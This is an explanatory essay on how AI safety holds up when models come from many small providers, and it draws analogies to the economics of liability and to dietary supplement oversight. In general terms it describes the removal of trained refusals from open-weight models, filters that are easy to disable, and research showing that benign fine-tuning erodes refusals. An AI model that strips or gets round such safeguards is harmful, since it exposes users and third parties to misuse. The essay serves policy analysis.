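# How safety holds up when AI models come from many small, unaccountable providers

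## Small model providers and why they are hard to hold to account

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, usually called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some companies keep the file private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the file, and thousands of individuals and small firms now alter published models, repackage them, run them for a fee or build them into apps. These sellers make up the long tail of the market, where each has few customers but together they may serve many.

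Most thinking about AI safety has focused on large companies. A large company has a known address, assets that a court can seize and a reputation it wants to keep, and it can watch for abuse on its own servers. Many small providers lack some or all of these. Some are anonymous, some own almost nothing, and some live where a foreign judgment is hard to enforce. How well safeguards (anything that keeps a model from causing harm) hold up in such a market depends partly on technology, since only some safeguards stay with a model when it changes hands. It also depends on economics, because someone needs a reason to keep the safeguards in place. The same economic problem arose earlier with sellers of dietary supplements, unlicensed online pharmacies and makers of phone apps.

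### From the developer to the user

The upstream developer is the organisation that trains the original model. It may offer the model only through an API, which lets customers' software query the model on the developer's servers, or release it as an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download, run and alter. The best open-weight models trail the best private ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Small providers therefore seldom work with models far behind those the largest companies sell.

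A provider is anyone who makes a model available to others. In April 2024, the non-profit Partnership on AI held a workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub. Its resulting report, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, sorts providers into developers, adapters, hosting services and application makers, and notes that attention usually goes to the developers. The many small providers need slightly finer categories.

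Fine-tuners take an existing model and train it further on a smaller set of examples, to make it better at contract law or Portuguese, or to make it write pornography. This costs little compared with the original training, but it changes what the model will do, sometimes drastically. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), which covers nonconsensual AI-generated sexual imagery, points to fine-tuned derivatives, rather than the original open-weight models, as a major contributor to misuse.

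Redistributors re-upload models that others made, often after compressing them to run on cheaper hardware. They may do no training or coding themselves. Their copies can remain available after the original developer withdraws a faulty release, because the developer takes down only its own page.

Hosts do one of two jobs. A model hub, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, stores files for people to download. An inference host runs the trained model on its own machines and sends back the answers. A hub handles a file only when someone uploads or downloads it, and doesn't see how the model is used afterwards. An inference host handles every request, so Partnership on AI likens it to an application maker, which can also monitor use.

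Resellers sell access to another company's model through their own account or server. They forward their customers' requests to the model's developer, which sees one busy account even though hundreds of people may be using it.

App makers put a model behind an interface with a single purpose, such as a companion, a tutor or a photo editor. They mostly add convenience, which can matter as much as capability. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a good interface removes the need for technical skill, for malicious users as well as honest ones. Its example is the deepfake app, a simple front end on an image generator. Minors have used these apps to make sexual images, and other people have used them against minors.

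Cost keeps few people out of any of these trades. Solaiman and colleagues priced the hardware for two of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at roughly $25,000 each, or $200,000 before servers and electricity, and DeepSeek v3 needed about $256,000 worth of hardware. But a provider can rent such machines by the hour, and a small version of DeepSeek's reasoning model already ran on a personal computer.

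A single app can also depend on several of these providers. Its maker may rent access from a reseller, who rents from an inference host. The host may run a redistributor's compressed copy of a model that a fine-tuner adapted from someone else's. Partnership on AI lists what each party could do about non-consensual sexual images: the developer can screen the training data, the developer and the adapter can add content filters, the hosting service can refuse models tailored to the purpose, and the app maker can detect abuse and take reports from users. But each can assume that another has dealt with the problem, and the same analysis warns that responsibility tends to get lost in long chains.

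### What survives a download

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and because that training changes the weights, anyone who copies the weights file also copies the refusals. Other protections depend on separate software or staff, so they are not copied with the file. Solaiman and colleagues note that when customers can reach a model only through an API, its owner can monitor requests, limit their rate, check who the users are and block them at any time.

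| Safeguard | Where it works | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Present until someone trains them away |
| Gaps in knowledge, left by filtering the training data | In the weights | Present, and harder to undo |
| Filters on requests and answers | Software on the provider's server | Gone, unless the new host runs its own |
| Monitoring, rate limits, account bans | The provider's server and customer records | Gone, unless the new host sets them up |
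| Correcting or withdrawing a faulty model | The provider's server | No effect on copies already taken |
| Licence terms forbidding harmful uses | A legal text | In force on paper, with nobody placed to observe a breach |

Safeguards built into a model's weights do not necessarily last. Anyone who can fine-tune the model can train it to stop refusing, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) records that people have done this to numerous open-weight models. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that this is ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Filtering the data this way makes misuse slower and more expensive but does not prevent it permanently. A model trained without pornography will still produce it after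 enough fine-tuning, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse*.

Some developers publish a filter alongside the model, as Meta did with Llama Guard, a second model that checks requests and answers for dangerous content. Honest app makers then don't have to build their own, but a dishonest one leaves the filter out. The *Singapore Consensus* calls such external safeguards trivial to disable on an open-weight model.

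Developers also cannot directly monitor a model after people download it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that no central point remains from which to observe how people use, adapt or share the model, and that nobody can retract it. Developers can hide identifying marks in a model to trace derivatives back to their source, but these marks are harder to maintain once the weights are public. They can also watch for abuse on their own paid services and guess that similar abuse is happening elsewhere, or scan the derivatives that people post openly. The framework acknowledges that these indirect methods still leave a gap in monitoring.

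*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) groups the available safeguards by stage: training data curation, training, evaluation, deployment, and monitoring after release. Safeguards applied to the data and during training change the model file itself. Most of the others are tasks that someone has to repeat for each new version and each new host.

Customers can also get around a private model's safeguards with clever prompts or, where the developer allows it, by fine-tuning the model through the API. But the owner of a private model can notice this and respond.

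A host that downloads a model can still install filters, keep logs and ban abusers, as the developer did. Whether it does so depends largely on the consequences it faces if it doesn't.

### Four tests of accountability

For the purpose of deterrence, a provider is accountable if it meets four conditions. People can trace its account name to a real person or company. A court with jurisdiction over it will hear the case, and officials where it keeps its property will enforce the judgment. It can pay from its own assets or through an insurer. And it has a business to lose, such as steady customers, a good reputation, or a place in a store that it could not easily get back.

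A provider's size doesn't determine whether it passes any of these four tests. A two-person company in Ohio that fine-tunes a model to write up dentists' notes would pass them all if it had a registered name, an insurance policy and a dozen clients who talk to one another. A student who uploads a model under a pseudonym fails the first, because nobody can identify them. A reseller abroad with a large turnover may be easy to identify and well able to pay, but beyond the reach of any court its victims can use. If its income depends on an American payment company, though, it still has a business to lose. Large companies can fail too. The standard example in the economics of accidents is an electric utility with assets of 100 million dollars that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage. The utility is easy to find but could not pay for that damage.

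Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, complain that economists have used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof injurer" as synonyms, although the first is hard to catch and the second is too poor to pay. The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. Checking the identity of everyone who uploads a model doesn't help victims collect from a provider with no money, and larger damages awards don't help when nobody can find the provider.

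Regulators also have trouble identifying small providers. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, observed that much AI policy assumed that dangerous models need enormous computing power. On that assumption, there are few developers to watch, their data centres are hard to hide, and the amount of computation gives early warning of what a model may be able to do. With small, hidden and open-weight models, regulators lose all three advantages. A rule that applies above a threshold of computing power does not cover a fine-tuner who needs very little.

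### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose a safeguard, such as a filter and a part-time employee to review what it catches, costs a provider $40,000 a year. Without it, there is a 2% chance each year that a court holds the provider liable for some harm and awards $5 million in damages. For simplicity, assume the safeguard reduces that chance to zero.

If a firm could pay a 5 million dollar award in full and has a 2% chance of owing it each year, its expected liability is 100,000 dollars a year. Spending 40,000 dollars on a safeguard to avoid that liability saves it money. A firm with assets of 50,000 dollars can lose only that amount, so its expected liability is 2% of 50,000, or 1,000 dollars a year. On purely financial grounds, it would go without the safeguard, even though the danger to the public is the same.

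The safeguard in this example costs 40,000 dollars, which is 2% of 2 million, so it does not pay for itself if a firm has less than 2 million dollars in assets. Raising the award to 10 million dollars does not help, because it doubles the solvent firm's expected liability but leaves the poor firm's at 1,000 dollars. Anonymity can make a rich provider skip the safeguard too. If it hides well enough to cut its chance of being held liable from 2% to 0.5%, its expected liability falls to 25,000 dollars, which is less than the safeguard costs.

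Someone is commonly called judgment-proof if they have too few assets, or are too hard to find, for a court award to matter. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) considers only assets, and applies the term to anyone who can't pay everything they owe. A person with 30,000 dollars therefore treats a liability of 100,000 dollars like one of 30,000. In Shavell's model, a party chooses how much care $x$ to take, and the probability of an accident $p(x)$ falls as care rises. If an accident causes a loss $L$, society does best when the party minimises $x + p(x)L$, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A risk-neutral party with assets $y$ smaller than $L$ minimises $x + p(x)y$ instead. The smaller $y$ is, the less each unit of care reduces the party's expected liability, and if $y$ is small enough, the party's best choice is to take no care.

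The severity of the judgment-proof problem depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell shows that the problem is milder under negligence, because due care removes liability altogether, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. In the example, suppose the safeguard halves the chance of an accident for which the provider would be liable, from 2% to 1%. If a court accepts the safeguard as due care, buying it still removes the full 2% chance of liability, and the break-even point stays at 2 million dollars in assets. Under strict liability, the safeguard removes only 1 percentage point, so the provider needs 4 million dollars in assets to break even.

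Shavell found shortcomings in each of the possible remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, direct safety regulation, criminal penalties, and extending liability to other parties who have assets and some control over what the injurer does.

Suppose the poor firm in the example sells through an app store. The firm earns well but owns little because its owner withdraws the profits every year. The store catches violations 30% of the time, and when it does, it removes the firm, which then loses 200,000 dollars of profit. The expected loss is now 60,000 dollars, which is more than the 40,000 dollars the safeguard costs, so the firm buys the safeguard without a court having to find the owner or collect any money.

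This result holds only under two conditions. First, the store must catch at least one violation in five. If it catches only 15%, the expected loss is 30,000 dollars and the firm no longer has an incentive to comply. Second, the owner must not be able to recover most of the lost profit. If the owner can open a new account the following week and win back three-quarters of the business, removal costs 50,000 dollars rather than 200,000. With a 30% chance of being caught, the expected loss is then 15,000 dollars, and the firm is better off violating the rules.

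### What the buyer cannot check

Customers might hold careless providers to account where courts cannot, by switching to careful ones, but only if they can tell which are which. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck et al.) sets out the usual classification of goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can judge clothes by looking at them before paying, and wine by drinking it afterwards. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) gave the name "credence goods" to a third class, which buyers cannot judge even after use.

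Darby and Karni's examples were repairs and medical treatment. A motorist whose car works after a repair doesn't know whether it needed the new gearbox. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, restate the original argument's two conditions: the seller has expertise that the customer lacks, and it is cheaper for the same seller to diagnose and fix the problem. Darby and Karni held that, under those conditions, competition leaves a persistent tendency to sell people more than they need. Later evidence supports them. One study that Chiu and Karni cite found that the general population of the Swiss canton of Ticino had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. Another, an experiment with taxis in Athens, found that drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city.

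A model's safeguards are credence goods in a broader sense, because the provider doesn't diagnose what the buyer needs, but the buyer still can't easily judge the safeguards through use. Seeing how a chatbot handles everyday requests tells the buyer almost nothing about how it would handle a suicidal teenager or a request for a nerve agent, which may come up once in a million conversations. The buyer also can't easily check what is behind the interface. Solaiman and colleagues note that an interface can conceal filters and other layers on top of a model, and that the underlying model can change without notice. If a provider drops its monitoring to save $40,000, its customers see no difference. This also weakens the fourth test of accountability, since reputation disciplines a seller only if bad conduct eventually becomes known.

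The theory of credence goods, which is about buyers who want quality but cannot verify it, fits one part of the AI market badly. Some people knowingly choose a safety-stripped model, an open-weight model whose trained refusals someone has deliberately removed, because it lacks those refusals. Other people are harmed without buying anything, such as those depicted in deepfakes. Giving customers better information, the standard remedy for credence goods, would do little for either problem.

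### When a gatekeeper can help

The app store in the worked example is an intermediary, a business that sellers need to reach customers or get paid. Model hubs, cloud hosts, search engines, domain registrars and card networks are also intermediaries. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold such parties liable for wrongs that they did not commit and did not mainly profit from. Kraakman defined gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer.

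Kraakman did not think this was generally a good idea, and set four conditions for it. Zittrain (2006) quotes them in *A History of Online Gatekeeping* and applies them to the internet.

There must be serious misconduct that no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer can deter. The provider with $50,000 meets this condition, but the dentists' supplier in Ohio does not. Hua and Spier (2024) reach a similar result for online platforms in *Holding Platforms Liable*. Platform liability is unnecessary when sellers have deep pockets and bear full liability. Otherwise, making the platform pay the damages that sellers don't cover gives it a reason to audit them.

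Making platforms liable for bad actors is justified only if their private incentives to keep them out are missing or too weak. Courts and legislators long assumed that commercial incentives led platforms to police bad actors well enough. Spier and Van Loo's *Foundations for Platform Liability* disputes that assumption. A store that takes a share of each sale loses money whenever it removes a seller, though it may lose more if customers stop trusting it.

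The gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever other routes the market offers. This condition fails when a banned firm comes back under a new name. It is also hard for a model hub to meet. Hubs can prohibit models altered for harmful purposes in their terms of service and take the files down, but anyone with a copy can put them back into circulation through another website.

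Finally, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Much depends on the kind of gatekeeper. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on some simple ground, from chaperones, who have a long relationship with a client and can watch and influence what the client does. A hub that receives files from strangers can be at most a bouncer, and it cannot always tell from the file what a model will do. A developer who rents a model to an app maker through an API sees the traffic month after month, so it is much closer to a chaperone.

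Kraakman also considered the harm that gatekeeper liability can do to innocent third parties. A hub that fears liability may turn away researchers and hobbyists along with the people it is worried about, and a card network may drop a whole category of merchants to get rid of a few. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) sets a stricter test. Because gatekeeper liability only supplements direct liability, it is justified only if the two together deter wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, which is hard to show.

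Courts and regulators can enforce rules through intermediaries only where users depend on them. Zittrain, writing when file-sharing was the main concern, observed that the newest peer-to-peer networks had removed the central websites that a court could hold responsible and shut down. Zittrain expected pressure to move to software developers, who might have to write programs that someone could recall or alter after a user had misused them. Developers who keep their models private already have that power, but those who release the weights give it up on release. A user can then run a downloaded copy at home without a host, store or payment company.

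## Dietary supplements, sold legally without prior approval

Anyone in the United States can sell a vitamin, a herbal extract or a muscle-building powder without prior government approval. Similarly, small AI providers can usually put a fine-tuned model on a hub without a regulator's approval. Supplement sellers have had this freedom since 1994, and chemists have since bought many of their products and tested the contents, so there is much more evidence on supplements than on small AI providers.

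### A legal market without a list

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 classified supplements as a kind of food. Before a company can sell a new drug, it must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and works. A supplement company generally doesn't have to show the agency anything, though it may have to notify the agency if it uses a new ingredient. According to *Analysis of Select Dietary Supplement Products* (Crawford, Avula and colleagues, 2022), the manufacturer must make sure its product is safe and its label true, and the FDA acts once the product is on sale, by inspecting factories, reading reports of side effects and removing products that break the rules.

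Companies also don't have to tell the FDA which products they sell. Senator Dick Durbin, who wants to change this, argues that the agency therefore lacks the information it needs to oversee the market (NutraIngredients, *Mid-year 2026*, 2026). About 4,000 products were on sale when Congress passed the Act. There may now be 100,000, but this is an estimate because no official list exists.

More than half of American adults take supplements. *Label Accuracy of Weight Loss Dietary Supplements Marketed Online With Military Discounts* (Crawford, Avula and colleagues, 2024) points out that many people wrongly believe the FDA has declared anything on the shelf safe and effective. They are unlikely to learn otherwise from experience, because supplements are credence goods, meaning that buyers can't easily judge their quality even after using them.

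### Finding the product but not the seller

*Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements* (Tucker, Fischer et al., 2018) reviews the FDA's warnings about tainted supplements from 2007 to 2016. It counts 776 products that contained an unapproved drug, which the label failed to mention in 98% of cases. Sexual enhancement products usually contained sildenafil, the active ingredient in Viagra, or a close chemical relative. Most of the weight-loss products contained sibutramine, which left the US market in 2010 because of its risks to the heart. The danger is greatest for people who are trying to avoid the drug. A man who can't take Viagra because he takes nitrates may buy a "natural" alternative that contains sildenafil, and the combination can lower his blood pressure to a dangerous level.

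Companies recalled 360 of the 776 products (46%). The FDA only published a notice for another 342 (44%). Notices became more common over the decade, and in 2015 and 2016 they accounted for more than 80% of products. Between 2012 and 2016, the FDA's warnings named no company for 306 of 443 products (69%). The lack of a named company probably explains much of the shift, since a company has to carry out a voluntary recall.

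An FDA spokeswoman told a trade journalist that these sellers are hard to locate, work from private homes, and sell through the internet, small stores and the mail, often declaring the parcels as something else (Long, 2014, *Researchers Find Banned Substances in Recalled Weight-Loss, Sports Supplements*). She added that stopping one major distributor may not stop the product. The FDA's detection methods reflect these sales channels. Of the adulterated products from 2014 to 2016, Tucker and colleagues could trace 39% to online sampling and 34% to searches of international mail. Both methods can detect an adulterated product without identifying its maker.

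The 776 products do not show how common adulteration is, because nobody knows how many products the FDA tested to find them. The count has kept rising. *Adulteration of Brain Health (Cognitive, Mood, and Sleep Enhancement) Food Supplements* reports 1,967 products for 2007 to 2023, but it uses a broader FDA database that also covers other kinds of health fraud.

Reports of harm give the FDA little help. It received 79,071 reports of adverse events linked to supplements between 2004 and 2021, or fewer than 5,000 a year, according to Food Safety Magazine's *U.S. Physicians Urge Regulatory Reform of FDA Dietary Supplement Oversight* (2026). But Tucker and colleagues cite an estimate of 23,000 supplement-related emergency department visits a year. Many patients and doctors never connect the symptoms with the supplement, or don't know where to report them. In one three-year period, poison control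 centres received over 1,000 more reports than the FDA.

Factories are easier to find than sellers because they have to register. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA inspected 800 of them and cited 49.1% for breaking manufacturing rules, according to ConsumerLab.com's *FDA Finds Problems at 49% of Supplement Manufacturing Sites* (2026). The rate was 47.6% for the 720 American factories and 72.5% for the 80 foreign ones. Those two rates imply a total nearer 50%, so one of the published figures must be slightly off. A citation is an inspector's observation, not a final finding, and the company can reply to it. The American rate was 61.5% in 2015 and 52% in 2020, but the FDA inspected a different selection of factories each time, so the improvement may not be real.

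The kind of fault matters as much as the rate. In 2020, the most common faults included having no specification for the identity, purity or strength of the finished product. Without one, a manufacturer can't check whether the product contains what it should.

The FDA inspects only a small fraction of factories each year. The inspector general of the US health department is auditing this work. HHS OIG's *Audit of the Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Dietary Supplements* (2025) describes the first step, which is to count how many factories have registered, how many are due for inspection and how many the FDA has inspected. The office expects to finish the audit in fiscal 2027.

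### After the warning

Pieter Cohen, a physician at Harvard Medical School, and colleagues tested whether recalls work. They started with 274 products that companies had recalled between 2009 and 2012 because of hidden drugs. In the summer of 2013 they could still buy 27 of them online, on average almost three years after the recall. Long reported that 18 of the 27 still contained a drug. Thirteen of the 20 American-made products were adulterated, so foreign sellers were not the main problem. The researchers could not tell whether some of the adulterated bottles were old stock from before the recall.

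The Council for Responsible Nutrition, the industry's main trade association, read the same numbers as a success. In *CRN Decries JAMA for Exaggerating Extent of Findings in New Study* (2014), it pointed out that 247 of the 274 products were no longer on sale and another nine no longer contained a drug, a success rate of 93%. This is a fair objection to anyone who quotes the two-thirds figure as if it applied to all recalls. But the researchers counted a product as still on sale only if its name, manufacturer and distributor all matched the recall notice, so the Council's method would also count it as a success if a seller sold the same product under a new name.

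Warning letters seem to work less well than recalls. Long (2022), in *Research*, covered a later study by Cohen and colleagues of 31 products whose makers had received FDA letters about banned stimulants. Only one manufacturer had recalled its product. Nine were still on sale an average of six years later, and five of those contained at least one banned ingredient. The Council's method gives a failure rate of 16% (5 of 31), compared with 7% for the recalled products, though the numbers are small and the drugs were different. One product contained 145.5 mg per serving of a stimulant that German doctors had once used in doses of 8 to 33 mg.

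Four of the nine products listed a banned ingredient on the label, so the FDA could have caught them by reading the labels. By this time the Council for Responsible Nutrition was also criticising the agency. The council's general counsel said that the risk to bad actors had to exceed what they gained by breaking the law. A letter that nobody follows up does the seller almost no harm, so even a seller who is certain to receive one isn't deterred.

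### What is in the bottle

Most buyers will never see an FDA warning about the product they take, so independent tests matter more to them. These include the two studies by Crawford and colleagues, who work for a US military health programme, and a test of sports products by Cohen, Avula and colleagues (2023), *Presence and Quantity of Botanical Ingredients With Purported Performance-Enhancing Properties*. Companies publish tests too. Since 2017, the manufacturer NOW has bought lesser-known brands online and tested them. NutraIngredients' *NOW testing of oregano oil sold on Amazon yields ‘disappointing’ results* (2026) and McEvoy's *Nearly Half of Vitamin C Gummies in NOW's Latest Testing Round* (2026) cover two of its latest rounds. SuppCo, which rates supplements for consumers, described its own tests in *What We Learned Testing 44 Supplements Purchased on Amazon.com*.

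| Source | Products and how the testers chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crawford and colleagues | 30 immune products from Amazon, May 2021: the first "featured" results with four or more stars | 17 inaccurate labels |
| Crawford and colleagues | 30 weight-loss products, June 2023, from 12 online companies that offered military discounts | 25 inaccurate labels; 7 products with hidden components |
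| Cohen and colleagues | 57 sports supplements bought online, each listing one of five plant ingredients | 23 had none of that ingredient; 7 had a banned one |
| SuppCo | 44 best-sellers from Amazon, 2025, in four product types | 22 fell short on the main ingredient |
| NutraIngredients | 35 oregano oils from Amazon, February 2026, bought by NOW | 21 fell short on the main ingredient |
| McEvoy | 25 lesser-known vitamin C gummies from Amazon, June 2026, bought by NOW | 12 had little or no vitamin C |

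None of these testers drew a random sample. NOW competes with the brands it tests, and SuppCo has since launched a certification scheme, so both gain when other products look bad. The academic teams have no such interest, but they bought only one sample of each product. Crawford and colleagues tested whether an ingredient was present, not how much of it there was, and their method could not detect minerals, vitamin D or probiotics.

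Even so, little-known brands seem to fail more often. About one in five products fail ConsumerLab.com's tests, a low rate that it attributes to testing mostly popular and established brands. NOW's gummy test also included five established brands, and all five passed. These results are consistent with companies taking more care when they have a reputation to protect. But half of the best-sellers SuppCo bought failed, so popularity on Amazon is not much of a guarantee.

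Label accuracy also varies widely by ingredient, which averages don't show. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, all 21 products that listed methylliberine, a compound similar to caffeine, contained it, but none of the 13 that listed extract of *Rauwolfia vomitoria*, an African shrub, contained a detectable amount. Only six of the 57 products came within 10% of the quantity on the label, but the 57 include 18 whose labels gave no quantity to compare.

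Most of these failures differ from the problem in the FDA's warnings. A vitamin C gummy without vitamin C cheats the buyer but is unlikely to poison anyone. The unlisted substances in the immune products were mostly mild, such as black rice in place of elderberry. In the weight-loss products, however, Crawford and colleagues found unlisted stimulants, including one the FDA does not allow in supplements.

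A supplement's label gives careful buyers some clues about whether it is accurate. Crawford and colleagues scored the immune products on seven questions, such as whether the product had a recognised certification and whether it hid its amounts behind a "proprietary blend". Ten of the 13 products that passed had accurate labels, compared with three of the 17 that failed. Part of the gap may arise because a label with two ingredients has fewer chances to be wrong than one with thirty.

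### Amazon's testing rule

The FDA often can't find a seller, but many sellers depend on Amazon, which makes Amazon a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense. It sold more than $12 billion of vitamins, minerals and supplements in the year to August 2023 (French, 2024, *Eurofins, other TICs dubbed 'gatekeepers'*). Amazon didn't act entirely on its own initiative. Science-Based Medicine's *Amazon goes where the FDA does not* quotes an FDA letter that held the recipient responsible for introducing unapproved drugs into commerce, and suggests that such investigations forced Amazon to act.

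Amazon's first rule, in 2020, required sellers to submit documents, including a certificate with test results. Crawford and colleagues bought their 30 immune products a few months after the rule took effect, so certificates alone evidently did not ensure accurate labels. In April 2024 Amazon began requiring sellers of muscle building, weight management and sexual enhancement products to have one of three approved organisations verify their test results.

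*Amazon's Third-Party Supplement Testing Mandate Explained* (Quattrone, Boiani and Melanson) reports that Amazon extended outside verification to all supplements in January 2026. There were seven approved testers by then, and they send their results straight to Amazon, so it is harder for sellers to forge certificates. Products for bodybuilding, sports, weight management, sexual enhancement and joint health must also pass stricter tests for undeclared contaminants. Amazon can remove any product that doesn't comply.

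A dishonest seller can still cheat in several ways. The seller sends in the sample, so the tested bottle may differ from the ones customers receive. An AI provider could likewise submit one version of a model for testing and serve another. Testers also don't check everything on the label. According to NSF's *FAQ*, for high-risk product types the laboratory tests the first five claims, then one more for every further one to five. A product with 20 claims would have eight of them tested, and the result is valid for a year.

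James Kababick, who runs a laboratory that specialises in finding hidden drugs, raised a more serious objection in French's article. The approved laboratories look for particular compounds, so the rule effectively gives cheats a list of what to avoid. Kababick counts over 600 known anabolic steroids and about 160 relatives of Viagra and similar drugs. The 2024 rule covered only a handful of these. Open-ended screening can catch unfamiliar compounds, but it takes far more work. Kababick also expected banned sellers to return under new brand names.

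Honest companies also pay for the tests. NOW estimated in 2024 that verifying about 50 products would cost it more than $100,000 a year, or roughly $2,000 per product. One of its vice presidents said the expense was unnecessary for a company with a good record, but well worth it if the rule helped clean up low-quality brands.

No published study appears to show whether the April 2024 rule has made a difference. The best test would be to compare the same kinds of high-risk product bought before and after the rule, but nobody seems to have done this. The closest evidence is two tests of SAM-e, an expensive supplement that was not one of the rule's three product types. NOW Foods' *NOW’s Latest Testing of SAM-e Brands on Amazon* reports that all 11 products bought in March 2020 were too weak. In October 2024, 20 of 23 brands failed, according to Vitamin Retailer's *NOW testing of SAMe brands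 from Amazon*. NOW chose brands that looked suspicious, so the results provide little evidence about the market as a whole.

The oregano oil and vitamin C tests came after the 2026 extension, and their results were poor. But there was no earlier round to compare them with, and some of the brands may not yet have had to comply, because Amazon notifies sellers product by product and gives each a deadline. The results show that mislabelled products were still easy to buy on Amazon months after the extension began.

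A different weakness of voluntary certification is that careless sellers don't apply for it. NSF audits certified companies every year and periodically retests their products, but none of the 60 products in the two studies by Crawford and colleagues carried a seal from a recognised independent certifier. Sixteen of the immune products carried phrases or badges such as "lab tested verified", which a hurried shopper could easily mistake for such a seal. SuppCo's new scheme prevents companies from hand-picking samples by buying each product anonymously from the brand's website, according to NutraIngredients' *SuppCo launches certification to verify actives in dietary supplements* (2026). There is no evidence yet on whether certification improves products or merely identifies companies that were already careful.

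### Whether the law should change

Supplement companies argue that the FDA already has the powers it needs. A product containing a hidden drug is legally an unapproved drug, however it is labeled, and the FDA can seize it or prosecute the seller. Daniel Fabricant, a former head of the FDA's supplements division who now leads the Natural Products Association, told Long that the agency lacked willpower. A company has 15 days to answer a warning letter, and failing to answer is supposed to lead to legal action. Cohen, usually a critic of the industry, agreed that the FDA could have removed the products in the 2022 study without a new law.

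The harm also concentrates in a few product types. Sexual enhancement, weight loss and muscle building made up 98% of the adulterated products Tucker and colleagues counted. *Prevalence of adulteration in dietary supplements and recommendations for safe supplement practices* also reports the most adulteration in workout, muscle-building and weight-loss products. Some of this concentration may reflect where the FDA chose to look. But the immune products Crawford and colleagues tested contained few worrying substances, which supports the industry's view. Missing ingredients, however, are also a problem in ordinary products such as oregano oil and vitamin C.

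The argument that the FDA can rely on its existing powers is strongest when the agency knows who the seller is. It doesn't show how the agency should seize stock from the unnamed companies behind 306 products, or prosecute them.

The American College of Physicians wants a much larger change. In July 2026, its *ACP says underregulated dietary supplements endanger public health* (2026) called on Congress to require FDA review and approval before any supplement goes on sale. The college also wants a public database of products and FDA power to bypass voluntary recalls. McEvoy's *The American College of Physicians Proposes Modernizing DSHEA Framework* (2026) reported that the approval rule would apply to supplements already on the market. The Council for Responsible Nutrition replied that reviewing every product would take FDA staff away from pursuing bad actors and would do little to deter sellers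 who already ignore the law. The first point has some force, since the FDA would have perhaps 100,000 products to review.

Durbin's Dietary Supplement Listing Act of 2026 would require less. Companies would have to send the FDA their ingredients, label text, allergen statements and claims, and the public could search the resulting database. Among industry groups, the Council supports the bill because it would show the FDA and retailers what is on the market. The Natural Products Association calls it a potential "litigation trap" and says the FDA already has enough authority. The American Herbal Products Association likes the idea of a list but objects to a proposed label number. In mid-July 2026 the bill was still in committee. It is Durbin's third attempt, and he retires in January 2027.

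Cara Welch, who directs the FDA's supplements office, said in a 2026 webinar that modernising oversight did not mean a renewed push for mandatory product listing, according to Epstein Becker & Green's *FDA’s Office of Dietary Supplement Programs Signals Key Enforcement and Policy Priorities*. The office plans to use guidance and selective rule changes within its existing powers.

A list would not reveal a drug that the seller leaves off the label, as happened with nearly all the products Tucker and colleagues counted. Cohen wants FDA staff to read each label before they accept a product, which would at least have stopped the four in the 2022 study that listed a banned ingredient. Listing could also help with anonymous sellers if selling an unlisted product were illegal. A retailer or customs officer could then refuse a product missing from the list without testing the capsules or finding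 out who made them.

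## Specialist models whose makers weakened safety without intending to

A small firm that adapts an open-weight model for a clinic, a law office or a help desk can weaken the model's refusals without knowing it, whereas someone who puts the active ingredient of Viagra into a "natural" supplement presumably knows what they are doing. The two-person company in Ohio that writes up dentists' notes would pass all four tests of accountability, but fear of a lawsuit only leads a firm to fix problems it knows about or thinks to look for.

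### How harmless examples weaken refusals

Fine-tuners usually start from an "instruct" model, which its developer has already trained to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. They then train it on thousands of examples of the specialist task, such as medical exam questions with the correct diagnosis. This training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's weights so that the desired answers become more likely, but refusals depend on the same weights. If the examples contain no dangerous requests, nothing in the training corrects an adjustment that happens to weaken refusals. Every example also pairs a request with a helpful answer, so the training reinforces only compliance.

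Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model gave more harmful responses after being fine-tuned on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) asked whether the new material or the fine-tuning process itself caused this. They had a small Llama model answer the questions in both collections, then trained it on its own answers. This weakened safety far less than training on the original answers, so the unfamiliar content or format seems to be the main cause.

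The damage to safety is often modest. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three small models on healthcare, legal and financial material and then gave them 200 harmful requests. In the two models that already had safety training, the share of requests they complied with rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest average rise was 10.3 points, for Google's Gemma-2 2B after healthcare training.

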